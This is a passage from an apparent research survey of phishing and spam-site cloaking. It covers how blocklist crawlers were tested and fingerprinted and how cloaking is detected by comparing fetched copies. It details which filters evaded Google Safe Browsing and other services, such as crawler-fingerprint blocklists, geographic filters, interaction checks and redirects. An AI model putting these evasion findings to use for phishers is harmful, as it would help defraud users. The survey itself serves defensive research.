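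Two studies of the Working Group's feed show how large the effect can be. *CrawlPhish* could detect server-side cloaking only when a site answered its request with an error. The crawler then tried again with another network address and user agent, and only 3.74% of these sites gave a different response. Zhang, Sun and colleagues set out to provoke cloaking by making their browser look like a crawler. Between November 2020 and July 2021 it visited 160,728 reported phishing sites, and 82.3% of them showed it no phishing content. That figure is too high if some of the sites had already stopped phishing. The studies also cover different periods, but a change in phishers' habits is unlikely to account for most of the difference between their results.

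### Correcting for detector error

Detectors also make ordinary mistakes, and where a study has measured these, a simple correction is available. Let p be the true share of cloaked pages in a sample and q the share that the detector flags. The true positive rate, TPR, is the proportion of cloaked pages that it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the proportion of other pages that it flags by mistake. The flagged pages are the cloaked pages it catches plus its false alarms:

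q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

On a test set of pages with known labels, the detector of Invernizzi and colleagues had a true positive rate of 82% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated share of cloaked search results from 11.7% to (0.117 − 0.009) / (0.82 − 0.009), or about 13.3%. The same calculation for the advertisements gives about 4.9%, which is what the study measured, because at that level the pages the detector misses and the pages it wrongly flags almost cancel out. Where cloaking is rarer, wrongly flagged pages outnumber missed ones. If this detector flagged 1.1% of a sample, the corrected share would be only about 0.25%, and most of the flagged pages would not be cloaked.

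These corrected figures only illustrate the method, because the error rates come from a different sample. That sample consisted of popular websites, which the researchers assumed to be honest, and counterfeit luxury shops, which they assumed to cloak. Ordinary pages among luxury-goods results may be harder to judge than popular websites. If that raised the false positive rate to 3%, the search figure would fall to about 11.0% and the advertising figure to about 2.4%. But Invernizzi and colleagues found that some of the popular sites carried cloaked advertisements and many of the counterfeit shops did not cloak, so both error rates are probably overstated.

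The correction is more reliable for *CrawlPhish*, because its error rates come from 4,000 hand-labelled sites in the same feed. Correcting for a true positive rate of 98.25% and a false positive rate of 1.45% lowers the cloaking rate from 31.31% to about 30.8%, and the rise between 2018 and 2019 remains.

The formula's FPR is the share of non-cloaking pages that are wrongly flagged, but some papers report false positives as a share of flagged pages. Wang and colleagues, for example, report that 29 of 317 flagged Google results, or 9.1%, were false positives. Using 9.1% as the FPR with a measured rate of 1.11% would give a negative number of cloaked pages. The correct adjustment removes 9.1% of the flagged results, which lowers the measured rate to about 1.0%. Whether the 29 pages count as false positives depends on the definition of cloaking. All of them sent different content to searchers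 and crawlers, but the researchers excluded them because the content was benign.

Correcting a prevalence estimate for the detector's true positive rate cannot account for cloaking that nobody has recognised. The rate is the share of known cloaked pages in a test set that the detector finds, and a page that has shown its harmless version to every checker is not labelled as cloaked in that set.

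## How security crawlers fare against cloaked pages

In controlled tests, researchers build harmless imitations of phishing sites, choose which visitors each site will turn away, and report the sites to the organisations that run or supply browser blocklists. They then check whether browsers begin to warn people about the sites. Because the researchers know what every site is hiding, they can count even the ones that nobody catches.

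### Testing blocklists with known phishing sites

For *PhishFarm*, Oest and colleagues put up 2,380 copies of PayPal's login page with PayPal's permission, each on a new domain with a form that sent no passwords. One group of sites showed the page to everyone, and the other five each used a different cloaking filter. The researchers reported each site once, to a single organisation, and checked desktop browsers for warnings every ten minutes for the next 72 hours. A pilot in mid-2017 covered ten organisations with 40 sites each, and the main test in mid-2018 covered five of them with 396 sites each.

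In the main test, crawlers tried to visit 1,333 of the 1,650 cloaked sites, and 306 of those (23.0%) were then blocked in at least one browser. Of the 271 uncloaked sites that crawlers tried to visit, 134 (49.4%) were blocked. Blocking took an average of 238 minutes for cloaked sites and 126 minutes for uncloaked ones.

According to the paper's abstract, cloaking made blocking over 55% less likely on average, but the effect calculated from the counts is slightly smaller. The share of sites blocked fell from 49.4% to 23.0%, a reduction of about 54%, and the result is the same when sites that no crawler visited are included. In the pilot, the share fell from 82.4% to 42.2%, a reduction of about 49%. In the talk *Wild Wild Phish*, Doupé, one of the paper's authors, says that cloaking halved the chance of blocking, which fits all these figures.

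Most crawlers got past cloaking. They retrieved the phishing page from 61.4% of the cloaked sites they tried, compared with 97.4% of the uncloaked ones. But browsers blocked only a little over a third of the cloaked sites that crawlers had got into, and about half of the uncloaked ones. Crawlers also retrieved pages from many of the sites that admitted only phones, yet no browser blocked any of those sites. Better-disguised crawlers would have reached more pages, but some step after the visit was also failing.

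The averages also hide large differences between organisations. The next table shows the share of sites that at least one browser blocked after a report to Google Safe Browsing or the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Google Safe Browsing supplies the blocklist for Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

| Who received the phishing page | Reported to Google Safe Browsing | Reported to the Working Group |
|---|---|---|
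| Everyone | 97% | 58% |
| Phones only | 0% | 0% |
| Certain desktop browsers in the United States | 3% | 34% |
| The same browsers outside the United States | 95% | 0% |
| Everyone except known security crawlers | 11% | 80% |
| Browsers that run JavaScript | 71% | 0% |

Google's crawler nearly always made its first visit from a predictable address outside the United States and did not return if that visit failed. A filter that admitted only American visitors therefore kept it out, while the opposite filter barely affected it. The Working Group's reports led to blocking in several cases where Google's crawler failed. Oest and colleagues concluded that the five organisations together could have overcome every filter except the phone-only one. However, they shared too little information to do so. None of the sites reported only to Google were blocked in Edge, Internet Explorer or Opera, which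 used other blocklists.

### Wider reporting and repeated tests

*PhishFarm* reported each site to only one organisation, so a site might have stayed unblocked because it fooled a crawler or because nobody followed up the report. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) reduced this ambiguity by reporting most of its sites to six organisations at once. The study tested 2,862 sites in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020 and monitored each site for a week.

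When sites were reported more widely, Google's blocklist did much better on uncloaked ones. It covered all of them in four rounds and missed only one site in a fifth round, with median delays of between 44 and 86 minutes. But in the September 2019 round, it covered only 64.8%. The researchers traced the drop largely to a fault at PayPal, whose crawler had stopped visiting most of the sites reported to it. Researchers who tested only in September would have concluded that Google's blocklist missed about a third of uncloaked phishing sites.

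Simple cloaking no longer kept a site off the desktop blocklists. Google's list covered every phone-only site, typically within an hour, and every site that turned away known crawlers, typically within 97 minutes. The corresponding figures in *PhishFarm* were 0% and 11%, but wider reporting may account for much of the improvement. Chrome and Safari on phones showed no warning for any of the phone-only sites, even though only phones could display the phishing page.

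Combining methods worked better for the attacker. When the researchers added a redirect from the reported link to a phishing page at another address, Google's coverage of the phishing page fell from about 94% to between 84% and 89%, and the median delay rose from about one hour to nearly three. Oest and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that such a delay could increase the number of victims by up to 20%.

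One round compared two ways of reporting sites to Google, using a separate batch of 54 sites for each. All the sites admitted only visitors from the United States. Google's blocklist covered 20.4% of the sites when the report contained only the web address, and 90.7% when it also contained a screenshot, the page's code and details of the visit. The fuller reports took longer to work, with a median of about ten hours, compared with 38 minutes for the few sites blocked after short reports. Only one round tested this, but the difference is too large to be chance.

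### Pages that wait for a person

*PhishTime* also tracked 4,393 real phishing addresses aimed at PayPal's customers. Blocklists were slow to catch 183 of them, and 96 went offline without appearing on one. Eight of those 96 showed the phishing page only after a visitor did something, such as moving the mouse or solving a puzzle.

For *CrawlPhish*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well cloaked pages evade detection. They set up 150 sites, 50 for each of three interaction checks: notification requests, fake CAPTCHAs and mouse movement. They reported the sites to six organisations and monitored for seven days whether Chrome, Opera and Edge blocked them. Chrome and Opera blocked none, while Edge blocked 21 of the 50 sites with fake CAPTCHAs, after a median of three hours.

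Microsoft SmartScreen, the service behind Edge's warnings, made those 21 blocks because it had classified the page's scrambled code as malicious software. It never identified the sites as phishing, so even these blocks do not show that a crawler passed the test. Flagging scrambled code catches some attackers, but it depends on how they write their code and could also flag legitimate sites that scramble theirs.

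The *PhishTime* tests included the same three checks and produced almost the same result. SmartScreen caught 42.6% of the sites with the imitation robot test after a median of about three hours, again because of the scrambled code, and no blocklist caught any of the others. The two research teams overlap and the figures are very close, so neither test is fully independent confirmation of the other. In the same *PhishTime* round, Google's list covered every site without cloaking and every site that only turned away known crawlers. Google was therefore clearly receiving the reports, and the interaction checks kept it from detecting the other sites.

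### Profiling the crawlers directly

Tests with imitation phishing sites are expensive because browsers often block a site's whole domain, so each site needs a new one. The tests also show only whether a site was caught, so researchers have to infer why from the visits it received.

Acharya and Vadrevu (2021), in *PhishPrint*, instead reported harmless pages and recorded the crawlers that came to inspect them. Since nobody had a reason to block these pages, thousands could share one domain. Each report contained a new web address, so the researchers could link every visit to the crawler that received the report.

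Starting in January 2020, the researchers sent most of the 23 crawlers 12 such addresses a day for 70 days. Crawlers visited 16,730 of the 18,532 reported addresses, in 348,516 sessions. About two thirds of the sessions came through VirusTotal, which hosts more than 80 crawlers and received addresses from several of the 23. The researchers analysed these visits separately, as if they came from one large crawler.

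The pages recorded each visitor's network address, signs of automation, and a browser fingerprint. The fingerprint combined the list of fonts installed on the device with the exact results of drawing two hidden test images, one flat and one using the browser's 3D graphics. The images vary slightly with the device's hardware and software.

### The defence score

Acharya and Vadrevu used a simple score to compare crawlers. Take one crawler and one check that a cloaking site might use. Let y be the number of reported addresses that the crawler visited, excluding those shared with VirusTotal. Let z be the number of these that received at least one visit that would have passed the check. The defence score is then

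z/y × 100

The score is the percentage of sites on which the crawler would have got past the check at least once. If the check looks for signs of automation, a visit passes if it shows none. If the check uses a blocklist, a visit passes only if the same crawler has not used that network address or fingerprint on an earlier visit. The blocklist starts empty and grows during the test.

Google Safe Browsing's crawler visited 591 of the reported URLs and shared none of them with VirusTotal, so y = 591. It scored 94.4 against a blocklist of network addresses, so it visited about 558 of the 591 pages from a new network address. It scored only 0.3 against a blocklist of fingerprints. The crawler had two combined fingerprints, and each could be new only once, so z = 2 and the score is 2/591 × 100, or about 0.34. On every other page, the crawler either repeated one of the two fingerprints or used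 a browser that could not produce one.

By the same reasoning, a crawler with d different fingerprints cannot score more than d/y × 100, however many visits it makes. If it never acquires new fingerprints, its score falls as the test goes on. Small differences between low scores therefore mean little. Norton's crawler scored 1.9 with one fingerprint, while SmartScreen's scored 1.7 with 17. Norton's scored higher because it had visited only 53 pages, compared with SmartScreen's 822.

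The score also assumes that the attacker has a record of every earlier visit. An attacker with an incomplete or outdated record would stop fewer crawlers. But the assumption is plausible, because the researchers had assembled such a record themselves with one domain name and a program for sending reports.

### Many addresses, few fingerprints

Together, the crawlers used 15,394 network addresses in 113 countries but had only 204 combined fingerprints. Acharya and Vadrevu later collected fingerprints from 1,007 volunteers and found 592 different ones, nearly three times as many.

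The table below shows the results for some of the crawlers. The network-owner score measures how often a crawler came from a network that belonged to neither a hosting company nor a crawler operator.

| Crawler | Network addresses | Combined fingerprints | Address score | Network-owner score | Fingerprint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 619 | 2 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 0.3 |
| Anti-Phishing Working Group | 2,726 | 6 | 99.1 | 62.9 | 0.6 |
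| PhishTank | 4,096 | 51 | 93.4 | 100 | 7.4 |
| Microsoft Outlook | 535 | 0 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 50 | 17 | 2.6 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Bitdefender | 62 | 46 | 9.1 | 79.6 | 9.3 |
| All crawlers | 15,394 | 204 | 33.4 | 65.6 | 1.1 |

Google had evidently put a lot of effort into varying its network addresses, which would have worked against a site that checked only those. But the site's owner chooses which traits to check, so a crawler that varies one trait can still be identified by another that stays constant. Outlook's crawler, which scans links in email, has the same problem within its network traits. It used 535 addresses, all in Microsoft's own network, so a site could block it by checking who owned the network.

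When a site combines several checks, a visit has to pass all of them, so the crawler's score against the combination cannot be higher than its lowest score on any single check. Even if Google had doubled its number of network addresses, it would have scored no more than 0.3 against a site that also checked fingerprints.

The combined score can be lower than every individual score. Suppose a crawler visits a page twice, first from a new address with a known fingerprint and then from a known address with a new fingerprint. The page counts as a success against each check separately, but a site that uses both checks would block both visits. The operator therefore has to change both traits in the same visit.

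A crawler doesn't need to vary a trait if enough real visitors share its value. A site that blocked a fingerprint shared by a fifth of its intended victims would lose a fifth of them. Google's crawler did not have this protection. In September 2020, Acharya and Vadrevu compared crawlers' fingerprints with those of more than 467,000 visitors to a website that studies browser fingerprints. The flat test images drawn by Google's crawler matched those of only 0.07% of the visitors.

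Fingerprints also changed slowly. In a smaller test in August 2020, the researchers reported pages to ten crawlers in two ways on the same day. Only about 5% of the network addresses appeared in both sets of visits, compared with 54% of the combined fingerprints. A month later, they collected fingerprints from five crawlers, and 71% of the individual fingerprints had already appeared in the study at the start of the year. A list of crawlers' fingerprints may therefore remain useful for months, while a list of their network addresses can go out of date within days.

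### Twenty evasive pages

To test whether these weaknesses mattered in practice, Acharya and Vadrevu put up 26 imitation phishing sites in February 2020. Six had no cloaking, and the other 20 checked for a capable browser, signs of automation, known network addresses, known network owners and known fingerprints. They reported every site to all 23 crawlers once a day for two weeks and monitored each site for a month.

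Chrome blocked the six uncloaked sites in just over three hours, and all the monitored browsers had blocked them within about ten and a half hours. No browser blocked any of the cloaked sites in the first four days. Opera then blocked one, after three PhishTank users confirmed that it was phishing. The domain registrar took down another on day 16 because of an abuse report that the researchers could not trace. The remaining 18 were still online and unblocked in September 2020, about seven months after they went up.

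People, not crawlers, caught the one cloaked site that a browser blocked. The experiment does not show how much each check contributed, because all 20 sites used all five. The fingerprint results suggest that fingerprint checks accounted for much of the cloaking's success against crawlers such as Google's, but checking the network owner alone would have been enough to detect Outlook's. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cloaked sites had their own domains while the uncloaked ones used free subdomains from the hosting company, but that difference could hardly explain a gap between three hours and seven months.

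### What changed after the tests

The researchers reported their findings to the companies, and several of the weaknesses no longer exist in their original form. *PhishFarm* revealed that Chrome, Safari and Firefox on phones showed no blocklist warnings from mid-2017 to late 2018, because a new system for saving mobile data did not work as intended. Google and Mozilla fixed this in September 2018. Google also began blocking phone-only phishing sites, which Oest and colleagues confirmed with a further test. After *PhishTime*, PayPal repaired its crawler and Opera added new sources of reports.

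Progress was uneven, however. Acharya and Vadrevu used their 2020 records to estimate how four crawlers would have fared against four of the *PhishFarm* filters. All four crawlers could now run simple JavaScript on more than 90% of the pages they visited. The Working Group's and PhishTank's crawlers had visited nearly every page posing as phones, but Google's and SmartScreen's had never posed as phones. Google may have relied on other organisations' reports to find phone-only sites, or used crawlers that the harmless pages did not attract.

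Nine of the 21 companies that received the *PhishPrint* findings acknowledged them, and six said they were working on changes. Some started installing more varied sets of fonts. Others replied that a wider range of network addresses would cost too much. Google paid the researchers a reward for the discovery and gave them three grants to continue studying its crawlers.

Fonts are the easiest part of the fingerprint to vary. For the test images, Acharya and Vadrevu recommended adding a little random noise in each session, as the privacy-focused browser Brave does. This prevents a site from matching an image to one from an earlier session. However, the change has to fit the crawler's other traits, or an anomaly rule may catch it.

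These scores come from tests of crawlers between 2017 and 2020 and may not reflect how the same services perform today. The tests also left out some of the protection that people had at the time. No real victims visited the imitation sites, and *PhishTime* switched off the phishing detection built into the browsers it used for monitoring. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, a study of Chrome versions from 2019 to 2023, explains that Chrome's checks on users' devices also feed Google's blocklist, so a site that turns away every crawler may still be caught when a victim opens it.

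The *PhishParrot* experiment of March 2025 is more recent, but it used the researchers' own crawler, so it does not show how much the commercial services have improved. Regular tests of those services would show this. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes a programme of this kind, which would use the *PhishFarm* system to measure how quickly browser blocklists respond.

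## Comparing copies of a page fetched from several vantage points

A crawler that might not pass as an ordinary visitor can still fetch the same page under several identities and compare the copies. If a site sends a counterfeit shop to one identity and a page of keywords to another, the difference is evidence of cloaking, even if the crawler's operator never learns which check the site used. The comparison needs a copy meant for victims and a copy meant for checkers. The checker's copy is easy to get, because identifying the crawler as Googlebot triggers many cloaking rules. It is harder to get the victim's copy and to distinguish cloaking from innocent differences between copies.

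### Two copies of a search result

For their 2011 study of search results, Wang and colleagues built a program called Dagger that fetched each page twice and compared the copies. It posed first as a person who had clicked on the result in Internet Explorer, then as Googlebot. The two fetches used different user agents and referrers but came from the same network.

Dagger then narrowed down the results in stages. It broke each copy's text into short pieces and set aside the pages whose two copies shared at least 90% of these pieces, which removed nearly nine results in ten. For the rest, it checked whether the person's copy contained the snippet, the excerpt that a search engine prints under a result. The snippet is a small sample of a third copy, which the search engine's own crawler fetched from the search engine's network. Dagger dropped the 56% of remaining pages that matched their snippets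 well enough. Finally, it compared the arrangement of the HTML tags, because a blog or news page changes its text far more often than its layout. This comparison takes considerable computing, but only about one result in twenty reached it.

Fetching both copies from one network can miss cloaking based on network address. Suppose a site checks only the visitor's address and shows its scam to everyone outside Google's network. Dagger would get the scam both when imitating Googlebot and when imitating a person, and would set the page aside because the copies matched. *Cloaker Catcher* lists cloaking by address among the things that earlier crawler-based methods could not detect.

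Wang and colleagues argue that the gap matters little for search scams. A site that detects the imitation Googlebot still has to send it a page. Sending the scam would risk exposing it to a security crawler, so the site is likely to send the keyword page or a harmless home page, and either one differs from the copy a person receives. To test this, the researchers fetched 20,000 cloaked search results again through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's own network. More than half of the sites checked reverse DNS, and Dagger had detected cloaking on all of them. But the sample contained only pages already known to cloak, so it was unlikely to include sites that had evaded Dagger by checking the address alone. The test shows that sites which check addresses often react to the user agent or referrer as well.

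### Eleven crawling profiles

Invernizzi and colleagues' 2016 system also varied the network. The next table groups its 11 crawling profiles by their settings. The "simple fetcher" downloads a page without running its code.

| Browser | User agent | Network | Search referrer | Clicks on the page | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fetcher | Googlebot | Google | No | No | 1 |
| Desktop Chrome | Googlebot | Google | No | Yes | 1 |
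| Phone Chrome | Googlebot | Google | No | Yes | 1 |
| Simple fetcher | Desktop Chrome | Cloud | With and without | No | 2 |
| Desktop Chrome | Desktop Chrome | Cloud | With and without | Yes | 2 |
| Phone Chrome | Phone Chrome | Cloud | With and without | Yes | 2 |
| Desktop Chrome | Desktop Chrome | Home | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Phone Chrome | Phone Chrome | Mobile | Yes | Yes | 1 |

To visit each page, the system loaded a Google search page, added a link to the target and clicked it. It did this instead of writing a referrer into the request because browsers follow complicated rules about when to send one. Some sites also checked for particular search terms. The system guessed these by fetching the page as Googlebot and picking the three most frequent words, since spammers fill the crawler's copy with words they hope people will search for. Once the page had loaded, the Chrome profiles waited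 a few seconds and clicked the largest element, then tried others until something new loaded.

Each of the 11 profiles fetched every page three times and cleared its cookies between fetches, which made 33 fetches per page and more than 7 million for the whole study. There were 55 pairs of profiles to compare, and the system represented each profile by whichever of its three fetches had produced the most network activity.

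### Measuring the difference between two copies

A cloaking site may replace the whole page or change a single image, so the system measures several kinds of difference.

To compare text, the system removes spaces and punctuation, cuts the rest into overlapping pieces of four characters and computes a simhash, a 64-bit summary of the pieces. Each piece is hashed to 64 bits, and each bit of the summary takes the value most common among the pieces, so changing a few pieces usually changes few bits. The distance between two copies is the number of bits in which their summaries differ. Two unrelated texts would differ in about 32 bits, while two copies of a page with different dates at the top would differ in only a few. The system does this once for the visible text and once for all the HTML.

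For images, it collects the addresses of the images in each copy and calculates the Jaccard distance between the two sets:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two copies of a page is 1 minus the fraction of images they share. That fraction is the number of images in both copies divided by the number in at least one. Suppose one profile receives images {a, b, c, d} and another receives {a, e}. They share one image out of five, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no images in common.

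The system applies the same formula to the page's structure and to the network requests the page triggers. It records each request's type, domain, path and response code, so a redirect to another site or an error for one profile increases the distance.

Screenshots show changes that barely affect the code, such as a new frame containing a large picture. The system converts two screenshots to shades of grey and counts the pixels that differ by any amount. This works only for profiles with the same window size. The system also labels each copy with up to ten topics, using a statistical model for the text and a neural network for the screenshot. It then calculates the Jaccard distance between the topic sets. Two pages about the same football match can have quite different words and layouts but similar topics.

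Some signals come from the whole set of fetches. The system records whether any code redirected the browser to another domain, whether Googlebot received an unusually small reply that might be an error message, and how many different domains the 33 visits ended on.

### Dividing by the page's own variation

Two copies of a page can differ substantially even when the site isn't cloaking. Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, visited pages on nearly 25,000 sites with five Firefox profiles, all in Germany, at almost the same time. One profile used an older version of the browser, one ran without a window, one sent no keystrokes, and the other two were identical. Across the 200,798 pages that all five loaded successfully, 52% of the elements appeared in every profile's copy and 24% in only one. Even the two identical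 profiles received different content.

Much of the variation came from outside suppliers, such as advertising networks. Demir and colleagues measured a mean similarity of 0.88 for elements from the site's own domain and 0.76 for elements from other domains, on a scale where 1 means identical. A detector could ignore outside content to reduce this noise, but it would then miss cloaked advertisements.

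Two visitors may load the same script from addresses that differ only in their session numbers, and a Jaccard distance would count these as two scripts. Demir and colleagues deleted such values before comparing, which changed 40% of the addresses they had recorded.

Invernizzi and colleagues measured each page's natural variation by comparing the three fetches from one profile with one another, using the same measures as before, and averaging the results. They then divided the difference between profiles by this average. In the example above, the image sets had a distance of 0.8. If repeat fetches from one profile differ by only 0.1, the ratio is 8, and the page is suspicious. If copies of a news page differ by 0.5 across profiles and 0.45 within one, the ratio is about 1.1, so changing the profile makes hardly any more difference than reloading the page.

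The ratio also helps detect small changes on stable pages. If a page has 20 images and the site replaces one, the distance is 1 − 19/21, or about 0.1. A fixed threshold high enough to avoid flagging the news page would miss this change, but if repeat fetches differ by 0.01, the ratio is nearly 10. *Cloaker Catcher* makes a similar criticism of fixed thresholds. Its method groups the simhashes from repeated crawls of a site and looks for copies that fall outside the groups.

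Three fetches give only a rough estimate of how much a page varies. Suppose an advertisement appears on one visit in ten. A profile that fetches the page three times will miss it 73% of the time and may record no variation. The chance that it appears in at least one of the 33 fetches across all profiles is 97%. The page can therefore look stable in one profile and different in another by luck. If the measured variation is zero, the ratio is undefined, which is one reason to keep the undivided distances too, as the system does. Three repeats are still common. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026), a study of web applications' network interfaces, also loads each page three times.

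Some innocent differences persist however many times a crawler fetches the page. CNN's website, for example, consistently sends different pages to phones and desktop computers. The ratio for such a site can be as high as for a cloaked one, so Invernizzi and colleagues relied on the topic measures and labelled examples to tell the two apart.

### Results on labelled pages

The 94,946 labelled examples were the 75,079 popular websites and 19,867 counterfeit luxury shops described earlier. The system fed all its measurements into a classifier made of many decision trees, each built with randomly chosen measurements and cut-off points. The researchers divided the examples into ten parts, then repeatedly trained the classifier on nine parts and tested it on the remaining one.

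The next table compares this classifier with an alternative that clustered the pages without using the labels. The last row shows the calculated score for a program that calls every page honest.

| Method | Accuracy | Cloaked pages found | Honest pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled pages | 95.5% | 82.0% | 0.9% |
| Clustering without labels | 84.6% | 61.1% | 9.7% |
| Always answering "not cloaked" | 79.1% | 0% | 0% |

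The accuracy figures understate the difference between the methods because four fifths of the examples were honest. Clustering wrongly flags about 7,300 honest pages in this collection, while the trained classifier wrongly flags about 680. The measurements carry information about cloaking even without training, but an operator who acted on the clusters would block many legitimate sites.

The trained classifier also depends on its examples because popular websites and counterfeit shops differ in more than cloaking, and it can use any difference that helps separate them. Its most useful signal was a redirect by code to another domain, which appeared on 41.8% of the pages labelled as cloaked and 0.62% of the others. The classifier may therefore miss a site that cloaks without such a redirect, or flag an honest site that uses one.

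The 0.9% and 82.0% figures also depend on the chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off would find more cloaked pages but wrongly flag more uncloaked ones. Invernizzi and colleagues found no cut-off that was clearly best, so each operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### Sources of error

The researchers inspected a sample of the honest pages that the classifier had flagged. Some sites had updated their content between fetches. The system set no time limit for completing all 33 fetches, so one profile might receive the morning's front page and another the afternoon's. Fetching the copies closer together would remove much of this error. Other pages had not fully loaded when the system took its screenshot. In some cases, a service that protects websites against floods of traffic had blocked a few of the fetches and shown a page saying that it was checking the browser. The profiles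 really had received different pages, but not because the site was hiding anything, and the classifier mistook the difference for cloaking.

The comparison also missed cloaking on unstable sites. Many of the counterfeit shops returned errors at random, even to the same profile, so their copies varied as much within a profile as between profiles. Dividing by this natural variation reduced the ratio and hid the cloaking. The researchers looked for signs that the shops were producing errors deliberately, perhaps after recognising the crawler, and found none. Other shops had closed by the time of the crawl and sent every profile the same error. The mistaken labels discussed earlier account for some of the comparison's remaining errors.

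### Which measures and profiles mattered

Invernizzi and colleagues tested each group of measures by training the classifier on that group alone and on everything except that group. The classifier missed the fewest cloaked pages when trained only on page structure, and did worst when trained only on screenshots, topics or embedded elements such as images. Removing screenshots from the full set caused the most misses, and removing page structure did the least harm.

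These results are compatible because a site that sends a completely different page changes its text and requests as well as its structure, so the text and request measures can usually make up for the loss of the structural ones. Screenshots are a poor guide on their own because many innocent things alter them, but they catch cases that the other measures miss, such as a site that changes a picture while keeping the same image address.

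The researchers also removed profiles one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss least affected false alarms. They began with the two simple fetchers in the cloud, then dropped the desktop Googlebot and the phone on a mobile network. The remaining seven profiles still performed acceptably. Further removals doubled the share of cloaked pages the system missed, which would mean about 36% instead of 18%. False alarms stayed fairly low even when only a desktop browser, a phone browser and a Googlebot remained, all on Google's network or in the cloud. Removing one more profile doubled the false alarms, so Invernizzi and colleagues call these three the minimum for an effective system.

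Using three profiles reduces the number of fetches from 33 to 9. But the order of removal favoured a low rate of false alarms, so a security service that is more concerned about missed attacks would want to keep more profiles. The result also depends on the test pages. The labelled shops came from sites that tried to recognise Google's search crawler, so a profile on a real mobile network added little. It would be more useful against a site that shows its scam only to one phone company's customers. Invernizzi and colleagues expected such cloaking to develop and recommended repeating the test regularly.

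### Changing the user agent or the network

The 2016 system can't determine whether a site reacted to Googlebot's name or to Google's network, because its profiles always change the two together. To separate them, a crawler has to change one and keep the other the same. Even then, the result depends on which combination of name and network the crawler starts from. The next table shows what three kinds of cloaking site would send to four visitors, assuming the data centre's addresses are on the site's blocklist.

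| The site checks | Home network, browser's name | Home network, crawler's name | Data centre, browser's name | Data centre, crawler's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User agent only | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Network address only | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Both | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

A crawler in a data centre that changes only its user agent will detect a site that checks only the user agent. It will miss a site that also checks the IP address, because the crawler's address already disqualifies it. Changing the user agent from a home network will reveal that site. In the survey of 2,421 phishing kits cited by *PhishParrot*, 1,983 checked the user agent and 1,660 checked the address, so at least 1,222, or about half, checked both.

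The largest test of user agents was *Understanding Website Behavior based on User Agent* (Pham, Santos and Freire, 2016). It requested pages from 1.3 million ordinary websites under six user agents, including those of Chrome, Googlebot, Bing's crawler and a little-known research crawler called ACHE. About 6.5% of the sites returned different response codes to different user agents. The Googlebot user agent received a "forbidden" message from 15,365 sites, Chrome's from 4,646 and ACHE's from 2,127.

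Sites often refused requests made under Googlebot's name. Google publishes its crawlers' addresses, so a site can tell that such a request is false if it comes from any other address. Pham and colleagues suggest that many sites were refusing the impostor, though some operators may simply have wanted to keep their sites out of search engines. A comparison that changes only the user agent to "Googlebot" can therefore provoke a reaction to the name or to the mismatch between name and address. Either reaction shows that the site treats clients differently, but the two are evidence of different rules.

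The same study found that, of the 717,000 sites that replied normally to every user agent, 201,000 (28%) sent replies of different lengths, though some differed by only one byte. The percentage is a poor estimate of how many sites change their replies based on the user agent. The researchers did not repeat requests with the same user agent, so they could not subtract natural variation, and they sent each user agent's requests from a machine with a different address.

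Wang and colleagues' crawler, Dagger, fetched each page a third time as a user who had not come from a search engine, to separate the effect of the user agent from that of the referrer. In one round of measurements, about 35% of the cloaked results depended on the user agent alone. Most of these sites were manipulating search rankings but were not malicious. Sites that also checked the referrer were nearly always malicious, so the signals a site checks can help an analyst decide which cases to examine first.

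*Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues, 2021) is the best-controlled study of the network's effect. The researchers visited 25,000 popular sites from a home connection, a university and a cloud data centre. On each network they ran both a standard automated browser and one altered to look like an ordinary desktop browser. All six visits to a page nearly always started within a second of one another, and every browser had the same connection speed and source of random numbers. The researchers repeated the visits for a total of three rounds and counted the requests to each outside domain.

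On the home connection, 18.7% of domains known for advertising and tracking received clearly different numbers of requests from the two browsers, meaning that one count was at least about 1.4 times the other. With the same browser, 8.3% of these domains differed between home and cloud, and 3.5% between home and university. For ordinary sites, the browser set-up mattered more than the network. The two set-ups differed in much more than the user agent, because the altered browser also hid other signs of automation.

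A few sites blocked one kind of visitor. Seventy-two never loaded from the cloud but always loaded from the other two networks, and 69 never loaded in the standard automated browser but always loaded in the altered one. Only two blocked the university network. Among all outside domains, 3.5% received more requests from the home connection than from the cloud, and 1.8% received fewer. Location-targeted ads should shift request counts about equally in both directions, so Jueckstock and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to domains that detect and avoid automated visitors.

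*The Blind Men and the Internet* (Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues, 2019), the group's earlier study of 5,000 sites, similarly found that some outside domains loaded content fairly often for home and university visitors but never for cloud visitors. The study also tested changing only the user agent, from Chrome on Linux to Chrome on Windows, and this made almost no difference to how consistently pages loaded across the networks. A user agent that names a crawler is evidently a much stronger signal than one that names a different operating system.

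Networks also produce innocent differences. Large sites keep copies of their content on servers around the world, and the visitor's network helps determine which server answers. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, visited websites in 14 countries through four commercial VPN services. Within the same country, different services led to different server addresses, and sometimes to servers in different countries. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers compared the servers' operators instead. A cloaking detector that treated a new server address as suspicious would raise many false alarms, and comparing operators would avoid most of them.

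### The cost of more vantage points

Cloud addresses are cheap, but a comparison that uses only these will miss sites that block all cloud addresses. Home and mobile connections are harder to obtain in quantity. Invernizzi and colleagues used their own home connections and prepaid phone plans, and needed an agreement with Google to use its crawling network.

A home connection can also slow down the whole comparison. In the 2019 study by Jueckstock and colleagues, the home equipment could handle only eight crawls at once, which held back the other networks because all of them had to visit each site together. The home connection also had about a third more failed visits than the university, and any failed visit can look like a difference in content. The researchers concluded that the home connection added little to what the university network had shown.

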